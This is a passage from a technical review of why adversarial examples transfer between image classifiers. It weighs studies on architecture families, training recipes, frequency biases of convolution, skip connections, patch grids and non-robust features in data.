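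Wu and colleagues also found that transfer rates varied widely within and between families. Examples made on VGG-13 fooled VGG-16 about 91% of the time, and vice versa, but examples made on VGG-13 fooled ResNet-101 only 10.8% of the time. The ResNets fit this pattern of higher transfer within a family less well, since examples made on ResNet-18 fooled VGG-13 (58.0%) more often than they fooled ResNet-101 (43.4%).

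These VGG networks were poor sources for attacking other families, whereas Su and colleagues had found VGG the best source. Wu and colleagues used versions with batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values and which the original VGG lacked. This may explain the difference, though neither group tested it. Whatever the reason, networks within a family such as VGG can behave very differently as sources.

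### What the similar networks have in common

Hwang and colleagues used spectral clustering to sort the 69 networks into ten clusters, a number they chose in advance. This method groups items so that similarity is high within each group and low between groups. Four of the clusters show the pattern best.

| Typical features | Networks in the cluster |
|---|---|
| Patches of 16×16 pixels, and the same grid of patches in every layer | ViT-S, DeiT-S, DeiT-B, ConViT-B, CrossViT-B, ResMLP-S24, gMLP-S |
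| Patches of 4×4 pixels, merged into larger ones in later layers | Swin-T, S3 (a Swin variant), Twins-PCPVT-B, Twins-SVT-S, NesT-T, CoaT-Lite Small, ConvNeXt-T, ResMLP-B24 |
| Convolutional, with 7×7 filters in the first layer | ResNet-50, ResNet-101, eight close variants of ResNet, DPN-107, Xception-65 |
| Design found by automated search, with 3×3 filters in the first layer | EfficientNet-B2, FBNetV3-G, ReXNet, RegNetY-32, MixNet-XL, NF-RegNet-B1 |

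Some clusters contain more than one type of architecture. ResMLP and gMLP, which have no ordinary attention layers, fall in the same cluster as the transformers ViT-S and DeiT (a version of ViT with a training recipe that works without extra data). ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, falls in the same cluster as Swin, a transformer.

How a network first divides the image into patches seems to matter a lot. ViT-S, with 16×16 patches, and ViT-B, with 32×32 patches, have nearly the same design apart from their size, but they fall in different clusters. The same is true of ResMLP-S24 and ResMLP-B24, which use patches of 16×16 and 8×8. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) also found in its own transfer tests that patch size affected transfer between transformers more than network size did, and that transformers with the same patch size shared much of their vulnerability.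 ViT and DeiT also transferred to each other better than to Swin.

Hwang and colleagues described each network by 13 design components, such as input size and activation function, and trained a regression model to predict a pair's SAT from the components on which the two networks differ. They measured each component's importance by shuffling its values and seeing how much the predictions changed. The basic type (convolutional network, transformer and so on) mattered most. The first layer and the input size mattered about as much as normalisation, activation function and attention, while depthwise convolution, a form of convolution that needs less computation, mattered little.

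This ranking needs some caution because the components tend to occur together. For example, most transformers use layer normalisation and the GELU activation function, while most ResNets use batch normalisation and ReLU. When two components nearly always change together, the regression can't reliably separate their effects. The 13 components also don't include the training recipe, so any effect it has will appear in the regression as an effect of whichever architectural components tend to go with it.

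*An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) describes ConvNeXt as very close to transformers in both design and training recipe. ConvNeXt's place beside Swin could therefore come from its 4×4 patches, its training recipe or both.

Hwang and colleagues resized adversarial examples when two networks used images of different sizes. Resizing weakens a perturbation, so it makes the two networks look less similar than they are. All 16 networks in three of the ten clusters use images of 256 by 256 pixels, but only two of the other 53 networks do. Resizing may therefore partly explain those three clusters.

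The choice of attack seems to matter less for the ranking of pairs. On a sample of eight networks, SAT scores from PGD and from AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, correlated at 0.98. Attacks designed for transfer gave similar results. A high correlation means only that the pairs keep roughly the same order. Transfer rates can still rise a great deal, as they did between ResNet-50 and ViT when Wang, Ge and colleagues switched to a better attack.

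SAT is also somewhat related to ordinary mistakes. When Hwang and colleagues averaged the outputs of two networks, pairs with a lower SAT tended to gain more accuracy. The correlation was only −0.32, though, so sharing perturbations is not the same as sharing ordinary errors.

### Changing the seed, the recipe or the whole network

Hwang and colleagues then measured how much SAT falls when the architecture stays the same and something else changes. They trained 21 copies of ResNet-50 and 16 of ViT-S with different random starting weights, and more copies with different learning rates and other optimiser settings. They also gathered 22 ResNet-50s and seven ViT-S networks with different training regimes. The percentages below convert each average SAT back into a transfer rate.

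| What differs | ResNet-50: mean SAT | As a rate | ViT-S: mean SAT | As a rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 | 69% | 4.21 | 67% |
| Optimiser settings | 4.05 | 57% | 4.22 | 68% |
| Training regime | 3.27 | 26% | 3.44 | 31% |
| Whole network (all 69) | 2.73 | 15% | 2.73 | 15% |

The converted rates come from averaging logarithms and converting back, which gives a figure further below the ordinary average the more the rates vary. For two pairs of networks with transfer rates of 5% and 45%, this method gives 15%, while the ordinary average is 25%. The 69 networks include both nearly identical and very different designs, so their rates probably vary more than those in the other rows, and their ordinary average is likely to be above 15%. The gap between the last two rows may therefore be smaller than it looks.

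Even so, the top row shows how much vulnerability two networks share when they differ only by chance. Adversarial examples made for one ResNet-50 fool another trained with the same data and recipe about 69% of the time, more than four times the typical rate across all 69 networks. About three in ten examples fail to transfer, so some of each network's vulnerability depends on its training run.

Architecture can't produce this sharing without training. Hwang and colleagues compared a fully trained network with earlier stages of itself on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. After 20 of 180 passes through the data, SAT was already 4.46, or about 86%. Before any training it was 2.84, or about 17%, but that figure is hard to interpret because an untrained network is right only by chance.

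Hwang and colleagues' table doesn't quite support their conclusion that architecture makes networks differ more than training does. For ResNet-50, changing the training regime alone cuts the typical rate from 69% to 26%, a factor of 2.6. Going from there to 69 different networks cuts it to 15%, a factor of only 1.7. For ViT-S the two factors are 2.2 and 2.0. As Hwang and colleagues acknowledge, the 69 networks also differ in starting weights, optimiser settings and parts of their training regime, so architecture isn't responsible for the whole fall in the last row.

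The table may also understate the effect of architecture, because the training regimes in the third row differ more than those of most of the 69 networks. They include distillation and self-supervised learning, in which a network first learns from images without labels. Two of the ResNet-50s learned from about a billion extra images, and at least one other has a different first layer from the standard ResNet-50. The networks in the third row therefore differ somewhat in data and architecture as well as in training recipe, and changing the recipe alone would probably lower SAT by less.

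To settle the matter, a study would need to vary the architecture while keeping the training recipe fixed. Even that would leave much of the question open, because all 69 networks learned from ImageNet, so the study can't show why very different networks share any vulnerability. General fragility may explain a little of this shared vulnerability, but Hwang and colleagues report no noise control that would show how much.

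### The same recipe for different architectures

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) came closest to that comparison in *RobustART*. They trained 49 architectures on ImageNet for up to 100 passes through the data, with the same simple augmentation and schedule for lowering the learning rate. They then made adversarial examples on each network with one-step FGSM at 8/255 and tested them on the others.

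The networks still fell into groups. Large convolutional networks such as ResNet and DenseNet formed one group, and small ones such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet formed another. A third contained ViT, DeiT and MLP-Mixer, although MLP-Mixer has neither attention nor ordinary convolution. Examples usually transferred better within a group than between groups. Swin fell in between, as did ViTAE, a transformer with some convolution built in. Examples made on these two networks transferred relatively well to all the other families.

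Tang and colleagues trained the convolutional networks with the optimiser SGD, but used AdamW for transformers and MLP-Mixer, which fail to train properly with SGD. This difference could be part of the reason why transformers and convolutional networks shared less of their vulnerability. But it can't explain why large and small convolutional networks formed separate groups, since both used SGD, or why Swin differed from ViT, since both used AdamW. These two results are good evidence that architecture affects how much vulnerability networks share, even when the data and nearly all of the training recipe stay the same.

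Some of the difference between the groups may still come from comparing a well-trained network with a poorly trained one. Under the common recipe, ViT-B/16 reached only 66.7% accuracy, against 76.3% for ResNet-50. With a recipe designed for transformers, ViT-B/16 reached 75.1%.

This problem seems hard to avoid completely, because the same setting can help one architecture and harm another, so networks given identical settings may not be equally well trained. Tang and colleagues found that switching to AdamW raised the accuracy of one MobileNet from 69.2% to 73.6% and nearly doubled its resistance to a weak PGD attack. The same switch mostly reduced the resistance of the ordinary ResNets.

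*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, after training both for 100 passes through the data. ResNet-50 and DeiT-S reached accuracies of 76.9% and 76.8%, and AutoAttack at 4/255 reduced both to zero. After adversarial training, DeiT-S classified 40.3% of images correctly under a 100-step PGD attack, compared with 32.3% for ResNet-50. Replacing ResNet-50's activation function, ReLU, with the smoother GELU raised its score to 40.3% as well.

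GELU is an activation function and so part of the architecture, although Bai and colleagues treat it as part of the transformers' training recipe. Their experiment therefore suggests that a small architectural detail, not attention, caused the gap. A separate test gives clearer evidence that the training recipe matters. Under an attack that pastes textured patches onto up to a tenth of the picture, DeiT-S scored 47.7% and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. Training ResNet-50 with two of DeiT's augmentation methods raised its score to 52.4% with no change to its architecture. One of these methods, CutMix, pastes part of one training picture into another, which somewhat resembles the attack.

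These tests measure how easily each network fails under direct attack, not whether both fail on the same perturbations. But the patch result shows that a difference that looks architectural can disappear when the training recipe changes. The same could be true of some differences in transfer.

Pinto and colleagues object to this kind of matching. They say DeiT performs well below its best under Bai and colleagues' recipe, which cut its usual training from 300 passes to 100 and dropped several of its usual techniques. Their own comparison of 13 convolutional networks and transformers left the recipes unchanged, so it can't separate the effects of recipe and architecture. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) instead gave convolutional networks the full 300-pass DeiT recipe. An ordinary ResNet-50 remained much less robust than DeiT-S, but the study tested unusual and corrupted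 pictures, not adversarial transfer.

Pinto and colleagues briefly trained convolutional networks and transformers on images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, where either half was enough to give the right answer. They then randomised one half at a time. Nearly all of the networks still scored close to 100% with random photographs, but fell to around 50%, no better than guessing, with random digits. Both types of network had learned to use the digit, which was the easier half, and ignore the photograph. Different architectures can evidently come to rely on the same pattern when the data offer an easy one, although the pattern here was a visible digit and not a tiny perturbation.

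Adversarial training can also increase the vulnerability that networks share across families. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found that adversarially trained networks classified only 13% of pictures correctly when attacked with examples made on other adversarially trained networks, compared with 33% when ordinary networks attacked ordinary ones. The pattern held for both convolutional networks and transformers.

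Low transfer between families also depends partly on the attack. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports only moderate transfer from transformers to convolutional networks with conventional attacks, and better transfer with an attack that also uses a transformer's intermediate layers. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) takes the highest transfer rate from three attacks on each pair of networks. It still found strong transfer within families and weak transfer between them, according to the summary in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2026).

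### Hand-designed features

If shared architecture were necessary for transfer, adversarial examples made on a neural network should have little effect on a classifier that works completely differently. Hsain and colleagues tested this with histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), a hand-designed method from before deep learning became dominant in image recognition. HOG turns a picture grey, measures the direction and strength of the brightness change at each pixel, and counts the directions within small square cells. A simpler classifier then learns to label pictures from these counts.

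Hsain and colleagues made adversarial examples on a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on four classifiers that used several versions of HOG features. FGSM examples at 4/255 reduced these classifiers' accuracy by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value. The same examples reduced the accuracy of the neural network AlexNet by 14.4%. They conclude that adversarial vulnerability is a basic property of image classifiers in general.

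Those numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers appear to have tested the classifiers on altered versions of the same pictures used to train them. For one version of HOG, the table compares accuracy on the training pictures, on pictures kept out of training, and on the altered training pictures at each of the two budgets.

| Classifier | Training pictures | Unseen pictures | FGSM at 4/255 | FGSM at 8/255 |
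|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 54.3% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 13.9% |
| Decision tree | 35.2% | 23.4% | 20.8% | 14.9% |
| Linear support vector machine | 42.0% | 41.3% | 27.4% | 17.7% |
| Kernel support vector machine | 74.3% | 33.4% | 31.0% | 13.2% |

The nearest-neighbour classifier labels a picture by finding the most similar training pictures. When the picture is itself in the training set, one of those is an exact match. Altering the picture removes that advantage, and the classifier's accuracy falls to slightly above its accuracy on unseen pictures. The kernel support vector machine also seems to have memorised much of its training data, and its accuracy falls almost exactly to its accuracy on unseen pictures. For these two classifiers, losing the benefit of memorisation could account for most of the drop at 4/255.

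Memorisation doesn't explain everything, because the linear support vector machine had memorised very little and its accuracy still fell from about 42% to 27%. At 8/255, all four classifiers did much worse than on unseen pictures. But Hsain and colleagues didn't test random noise of the same size, so these results don't show whether the adversarial direction mattered or whether any fine pattern would have spoiled the edge measurements. FGSM lowered accuracy more than PGD in every case. This fits the second, simpler explanation, because FGSM changes every colour value by the full budget, while PGD often changes some by less.

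### People who see the picture for a moment

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) included proper controls in a test on 38 people, reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They made targeted examples on ten convolutional networks at once, some of which had an extra first layer that blurs the edges of the picture, roughly as the human eye does. The perturbation budget was 32/255, twice the usual 16/255 and large enough for people to notice on the screen.

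Each person saw a picture for about 65 milliseconds, then a series of random patterns to interrupt further processing, and then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". People were less accurate on adversarial pictures than on unaltered ones. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size and general texture. The flipped perturbation changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. It also caused fewer human errors than the normal one. This difference was clear for cats and dogs and for vegetables, but marginal for spiders and snakes.

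The flipped control isn't perfect. A perturbation that follows an object's edges can blur them, but it no longer lines up with them when flipped upside down. People might make more mistakes with the original version for that reason alone.

In another condition, people saw a picture of something other than a cat or dog, such as an aeroplane, altered towards either "cat" or "dog", and had to choose one of the two. Both answers were wrong, so a loss of image quality alone should not have favoured either. In all three groups of pictures, more than half the time, people chose the label that the perturbation was meant to make the networks give. The perturbation limit was slightly larger in this condition, at 40/255.

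Human brains have many feedback connections that these networks lack, and people don't learn to see from ImageNet's labels. So at least some perturbations affect very different visual systems in the same direction, and this doesn't require a common architecture. But the result may not apply to the smaller perturbations in Hwang and colleagues' comparison. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their attack often changed textures and disrupted or strengthened edges. A perturbation as large as theirs, if aimed at "dog", may contain real traces of a dog. With no time limit, people generally still recognised the original object.

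## How could an architecture give its networks the same weak directions?

Networks of similar design tend to share adversarial examples, even though each network learns its own weights. If the design causes this, something in it must make the networks sensitive to the same patterns of pixels. The best understood candidate is convolution.

### Why convolution favours waves

To see what follows from using the same weights at every position, take a single row of N pixels and one filter with weights w₀ to wₖ₋₁. The output at position n is

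yₙ = w₀xₙ + w₁xₙ₊₁ + … + wₖ₋₁xₙ₊ₖ₋₁

where positions past the end of the row wrap around to the start. Let the input be a wave, xₙ = e^(iωn), which is a compact way to write a cosine and a sine of frequency ω together. The wave must complete a whole number of cycles in the row. Moving j pixels along it multiplies its value by e^(iωj), so

yₙ = (w₀ + w₁e^(iω) + … + wₖ₋₁e^(iω(k−1))) · xₙ = H(ω) · xₙ

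The factor H(ω) is the same at every position, so the layer only shifts the wave and makes it stronger or weaker. If each position had its own weights, H would vary along the row and distort the wave.

For example, the filter (−1, 1) subtracts each pixel from the next. It turns the rapid wave (1, −1, 1, −1) into (−2, 2, −2, 2), doubling its strength. The slower wave (1, 0, −1, 0) becomes (−1, −1, 1, 1), which is 1.4 times as strong, and a constant row becomes zeros. Any row of pixels is a sum of such waves, and waves of different frequencies are perpendicular. So among inputs of equal strength, a wave at the frequency where H is largest produces the strongest output.

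Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, proved the equivalent result for two-dimensional pictures with several colour channels. It also holds for stacks of convolutional layers with normalisation or a skip connection (a shortcut past some layers, as in ResNet), but only without activation functions. In such a linear network, adding a given wave changes the output by the same amount for every picture, which would explain how one pattern can disturb many pictures.

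The proof doesn't determine which wave is most harmful, because H depends on the learned weights. But for a small filter, H is a sum of only a few terms and changes slowly with ω, so the filter can't respond strongly to one frequency and weakly to its close neighbours. Two networks would therefore be sensitive to many of the same waves if their preferred frequencies were similar, even if they weren't identical.

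Real networks do have activation functions, so Tsuzuku and Sato tested the idea on four networks trained on ImageNet. They looked for the wave that changed the most predicted labels on average across the four, then added that same wave to every picture. The table gives the percentage of pictures whose predicted label changed.

| Change added to every picture | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
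|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 10/255 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| Random noise, 20/255 | 14.9 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| One wave, 10/255 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 49.7 | 36.8 |
| One wave, 20/255 | 62.3 | 68.5 | 76.3 | 63.5 |

The wave changed about twice as many answers as noise with double the perturbation budget. The researchers chose the wave using the same four networks they tested it on, so the result doesn't show how well it would work on unseen networks, but they chose only its horizontal and vertical frequencies. The most harmful waves had low to middle frequencies, where the universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had computed also seemed to be concentrated.

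On smaller datasets, Tsuzuku and Sato compared convolutional networks with a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit has a separate weight for every input. In most cases the perceptron was not especially sensitive to any particular frequency. This supports the idea that shared weights cause the sensitivity in convolutional networks, although the two kinds of network differ in many other ways.

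### What small filters add

Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, tested two properties of convolution, shared weights and small filters. They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, with both properties, only one of them, or neither. Only the networks with both had adversarial perturbations strongly concentrated in high frequencies, meaning patterns that change over a few pixels.

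Their explanation relies on the Fourier uncertainty principle. A pattern confined to a few pixels must contain a wide range of frequencies, so a small filter can't respond to low frequencies alone. They proved that, in networks without activation functions, shrinking the filters shifts the network's overall weights towards high frequencies.

They also added a faint class-specific signal to every training and test picture, at low, middle or high frequencies. The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, of networks with three hidden layers and no activation functions. Without the added signal, these networks score roughly 40%.

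| Type of network | Shared weights | Small filters | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | no | no | 100.0 | 46.4 | 41.2 |
| Convolution with filters as wide as the picture | yes | no | 100.0 | 39.8 | 41.0 |
| Small filters with separate weights at each position | no | yes | 100.0 | 47.4 | 54.7 |
| Ordinary convolution | yes | yes | 100.0 | 94.2 | 98.5 |

All four networks received the same high-frequency signal, but only ordinary convolution made nearly full use of it. So an architecture can determine which predictive patterns a network learns from its data, and different networks with ordinary convolution would tend to learn the same ones.

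Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 had lower-frequency perturbations than a ResNet-18 of similar accuracy. A transformer's first layer still involves a kind of convolution, because it applies the same weights to every patch. When Ortega Caro and colleagues gave each patch its own weights, the perturbations shifted to even lower frequencies. But a direct attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of pictures for every network they tested, so avoiding convolution did not make the networks safer.

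*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) also reports that adversarial examples work mainly through middle and high frequencies in convolutional networks, and through low and middle frequencies in transformers. Both are vulnerable in the middle range, which may allow some transfer between them. According to the review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), transformers are also much more sensitive than convolutional networks to changes in phase (the positions of the waves that make up an image), especially at low frequencies.

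Phase matters for transfer because two perturbations can have the same frequency and still point in unrelated directions. The waves (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) differ only by a shift of one pixel, but they are perpendicular. Two networks whose perturbations have similar frequencies may therefore not share adversarial examples. Frequency may also be too crude a description. *Frame the adversary* (2026) presents an attack that exploits weaknesses beyond a simple split into high and low frequencies, and leaves the question of how these weaknesses relate to biases shared by different architectures to future work.

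### Directions an architecture learns most easily

The effect of an architecture isn't limited to waves. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, made many simple datasets of 32 by 32 grey images. In each dataset, a single pattern v separated two classes, and everything else was noise:

x = εyv + noise

Here y is +1 or −1 depending on the class, and ε is the strength of the pattern. The noise is perpendicular to v, so a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly whatever v is. The researchers used a different wave as v in each dataset and trained several convolutional networks on 10,000 images from each. VGG, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 fitted nearly all the training images, but they did well on new images only for some waves, and plain logistic regression did better.

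Pooling layers, which shrink the picture inside the network, caused much of this difference. If a layer keeps only every second pixel, the rapid wave (1, −1, 1, −1) becomes (1, 1), the same as a constant row. A signal at one frequency then mixes with noise from another. With the pooling layers removed, the networks did about equally well on all waves.

To find an architecture's preferred directions in general, they used no training data at all. They gave the network random weights many times over, calculated the gradient g of its output with respect to the input each time, and averaged the results into a matrix:

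C = average of g gᵀ

For a unit vector v, vᵀCv is an untrained network's average squared response to a small step along v. The neural anisotropy directions are the eigenvectors of C, ordered from the strongest response to the weakest. They differ greatly between architectures. ResNet-18's directions combine many separate frequencies, and DenseNet-121's don't run in order from low frequencies to high.

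These directions also matter for real pictures. In one experiment, the researchers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 pictures containing a small artificial pattern that revealed the class, then tested it on ordinary pictures. The network relied on the pattern and did very badly on the test when the pattern lay along one of the first directions, but accuracy hardly suffered when it lay along one of the last. In another experiment, they reversed the order of the directions in every picture, which loses no information. Several convolutional networks still fitted the training set almost perfectly, but their test accuracy was much lower.

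This suggests how architecture could produce shared weaknesses. If the data contain several patterns that predict the label, networks of the same design will tend to learn the same ones first, and an attacker could then fool them all by reversing those patterns in an image. This would also fit the finding that adversarial examples transfer less often between architecture families, whose preferred directions differ. But Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured learning and accuracy, and did not test whether adversarial examples transfer more often between networks with similar directions.

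### Skip connections and patches

With a skip connection, a block that computes f turns z into z + f(z). For two blocks in a row, the gradient contains the product

(1 + f₂′)(1 + f₁′) = 1 + f₁′ + f₂′ + f₂′f₁′

Each term corresponds to one path through the network. The 1 corresponds to the path that skips both blocks, and the last term to the path through both. *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) multiplied the gradient by a factor γ below 1 each time it passed through a block. With γ = 0.5, the terms for one block are multiplied by 0.5 and the term for both blocks by 0.25, so the attack relies more on short paths.

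Altering the gradients this way made adversarial examples transfer better. Examples made on DenseNet-201 using PGD at 16/255 fooled Inception-v3 36.0% of the time with ordinary gradients and 65.5% with altered ones. The rate rose from 26.6% to 44.8% for ResNet-152, and from 23.2% to 28.9% for ResNet-18. Inception-v3 has no skip connections, so the benefit can't come from a shared weakness in them. The gradient through long paths probably depends more on the details of the source network, so attacks that follow this gradient fit that network too closely.

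Wang, Mo and colleagues tested this idea on other architectures in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024). Inception-v3 has parallel paths with different numbers of convolutions, so they weakened the gradient more on the paths with more convolutions. Adversarial examples made on Inception-v3 then fooled VGG-16 45.4% of the time, up from 29.7%. For examples made on the vision transformer ViT-B, the rate rose from 16.3% to 21.0%. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) similarly found that transformers' examples transferred better when the attack ignored the gradient through the attention units.

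Wu and colleagues argue that networks with more skip connections are better sources for attacks. Their figures support this only weakly for ResNets. With ordinary gradients, the transfer rates from five ResNets with 18 to 152 layers were all between 23% and 27%. The three DenseNets, which have more connections between layers, reached 31% to 36%, but they also differ from ResNets in other ways. To find out whether skip connections increase sharing, researchers would have to train otherwise similar networks with and without them. The experiments with altered gradients don't make this comparison, because they change only the attack.

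The way a transformer divides a picture into a grid of patches could affect transfer. Tsuzuku and Sato showed that when a filter moves more than one pixel at a time, its weak directions can combine several waves, because the layer can't fully separate those waves. For a picture 224 pixels wide and high, a linear layer that cuts it into 16 by 16 patches can combine up to 256 waves in one direction. With 4 by 4 patches, it can combine up to 16, and a convolution that moves one pixel at a time keeps every wave separate. The derivation covers only the first layer, but it may explain why patch size seems to matter so much for transfer between transformers.

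Some direct evidence also points to the grid. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021), adversarial noise confined to one patch still worked well when moved to another patch, but could lose much of its effect when it no longer lined up with the grid. The noise didn't transfer to other networks. Noise that depends on one network's grid should fail on a network with a different grid or none.

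### The data change which frequencies are weak

Convolution alone doesn't determine the weak frequencies, because the same architecture's sensitivity to waves also depends on what it learned from. In Tsuzuku and Sato's results, a single wave changed 95.8% of VGG's answers on CIFAR-100 at a budget of 10/255, but only 0.1% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at three times that budget.

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, studied this dependence using ResNet-18 on three datasets. They restricted PGD to one frequency at a time by removing all the others from the gradient. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best. On ImageNet and its smaller subset TinyImageNet, networks were most sensitive to low and middle frequencies. VGG-16 showed the same pattern, and shrinking the ImageNet pictures didn't remove it.

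The datasets differ similarly in how much useful information their pictures hold at low frequencies. When Maiya and colleagues randomly removed 90% of the lowest frequency band during training, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet.

So small filters don't always lead to high-frequency weaknesses. Ortega Caro and colleagues also found that their different architectures had similar perturbations on MNIST, which has little useful high-frequency information. Small filters seem to make high-frequency patterns easier to learn, but the data must contain useful ones. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) likewise concludes that the frequencies of perturbations depend on both the dataset and the network's bias.

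The Maiya comparison changes the whole dataset at once, including its labels and subjects. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) ran a more controlled test in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*. They measured the margin, which is the distance from a picture to the decision boundary, separately for different sets of directions. They first used artificial data in 100 dimensions, only one of which predicted the label. The trained network's boundary was close along the predictive direction, with a median margin of 2.5, but far away within three random directions perpendicular to it, where the median margin was 102.

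For networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. When the same architectures were trained on pictures with the low and high frequencies swapped, the small margins largely moved to the high frequencies. The labels, subjects and amount of information were unchanged, so the shift must have come from moving the patterns to different frequencies. The new margins weren't an exact mirror image of the old ones, which may be due to the architecture's own biases. The effect was less clear on CIFAR-10 because margins there were fairly even to begin with.

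The group also removed a weakness by removing the pattern behind it from the training data. They trained a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 pictures without high frequencies, and its margins at those frequencies became large. A network already trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 changed in the same way after a few more passes through the filtered pictures. Training on filtered pictures alone lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by only about 3%.

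These experiments are strong evidence that the data determine where a convolutional network's weak directions can lie. But the architecture affects which of the available patterns the network learns.

### Random networks have unrelated weak directions

An architecture can also produce adversarial examples without any training data. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves this for fully connected networks with random weights in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. These networks use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero, and classify an input by the sign of a single output. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to a wide range of layer widths, as long as the number of layers stays fixed.

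The reason is that such a network is almost linear near any given input x, so its output is roughly g·x, where g is its gradient. In d dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to x, which makes the output small, typically about

‖g‖ × ‖x‖ / √d

A step of length t along the gradient g changes the output by t × ‖g‖. A step of about ‖x‖/√d, multiplied by a constant that can grow with depth, is therefore enough to reverse the answer. For a picture with 150,528 colour values, ‖x‖/√d is roughly 1/388 of the picture's length. But Bartlett and colleagues also proved that extremely deep random networks give almost the same output for every input, so these networks have no adversarial examples of this kind.

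None of this explains why two networks would share adversarial examples. Bartlett and colleagues' proof shows that, at a fixed input, the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction. They don't discuss transfer, but it follows that the gradients of two independent networks are no better aligned than two random directions. A change to the input just large enough to reverse the first network's answer would typically move the second network's output by only about 1/388 of the amount needed, and half the time in the wrong direction.

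Convolution and pooling make some gradient directions much more likely than others. If the random gradients were spread evenly over only 100 dimensions, two of them would typically have a cosine of about 0.1 or −0.1. The average cosine would still be zero, because reversing all the weights in the last layer reverses the gradient, and with random weights both versions are equally likely.

With a thousand possible labels, a strong disturbance might change both networks' answers whichever way it pushes them. A shared architecture could therefore cause some untargeted transfer even between random networks. Architecture alone couldn't make both networks give the same chosen wrong label more often than chance, because for that they must have learned to connect the same patterns with the same labels.

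## Do networks pick up the same fragile patterns from shared data?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks share adversarial examples because they learn the same fragile patterns from their training pictures. On this account, ordinary photographs contain patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to people. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, so separately trained networks learn many of the same ones. A perturbation that reverses those patterns for one network also reverses them for the others.

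### Useful features and fragile ones

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. They scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the dataset. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

In other words, the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has changed every picture in the worst way that the perturbation budget allows:

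average of [lowest value of y · f(x + δ) over all allowed changes δ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second test even with γ = 0, so an attacker can make the average negative.

For example, suppose a small picture has 3,072 colour values, and a fixed pattern makes each value 0.005 higher or lower depending on the class. That shift is little more than one brightness level, and random variation of about 0.2 hides it, so a single colour value identifies the class only 51% of the time. But a feature that adds up all 3,072 values, each with the sign it has in the pattern, is right 92% of the time, because most of the random variation cancels out. An attacker can reverse the pattern by moving every value 0.01 against it, which is less than three brightness levels. The same feature is then right only 8% of the time, and the average in the formulas falls from about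 0.81 to −0.81.

All networks that learn to use the same fragile pattern will fail under the same perturbation, whatever their starting weights. Ordinary training does nothing to discourage the use of such patterns, because the loss depends on how well a feature predicts the label, not on how easily an attacker could reverse it.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects that the definition of non-robust features is too loose because every dataset would have them. Every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that gives the same values on all real pictures and differs only on altered ones. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows some artificial cases, such as a useful robust feature combined with a useless non-robust one. They reply that, in their main experiment, a network couldn't have learned to classify ordinary pictures from such combinations.

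### Learning from pictures that all look mislabelled

That experiment had four steps:

1. Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the normal way.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target class and used 100 steps of PGD to find a nearly identical picture that the ResNet-50 assigned to that class.
3. They gave the altered picture the target class as its new label, so a picture that plainly showed a dog might now have the label "cat".
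4. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone, then tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

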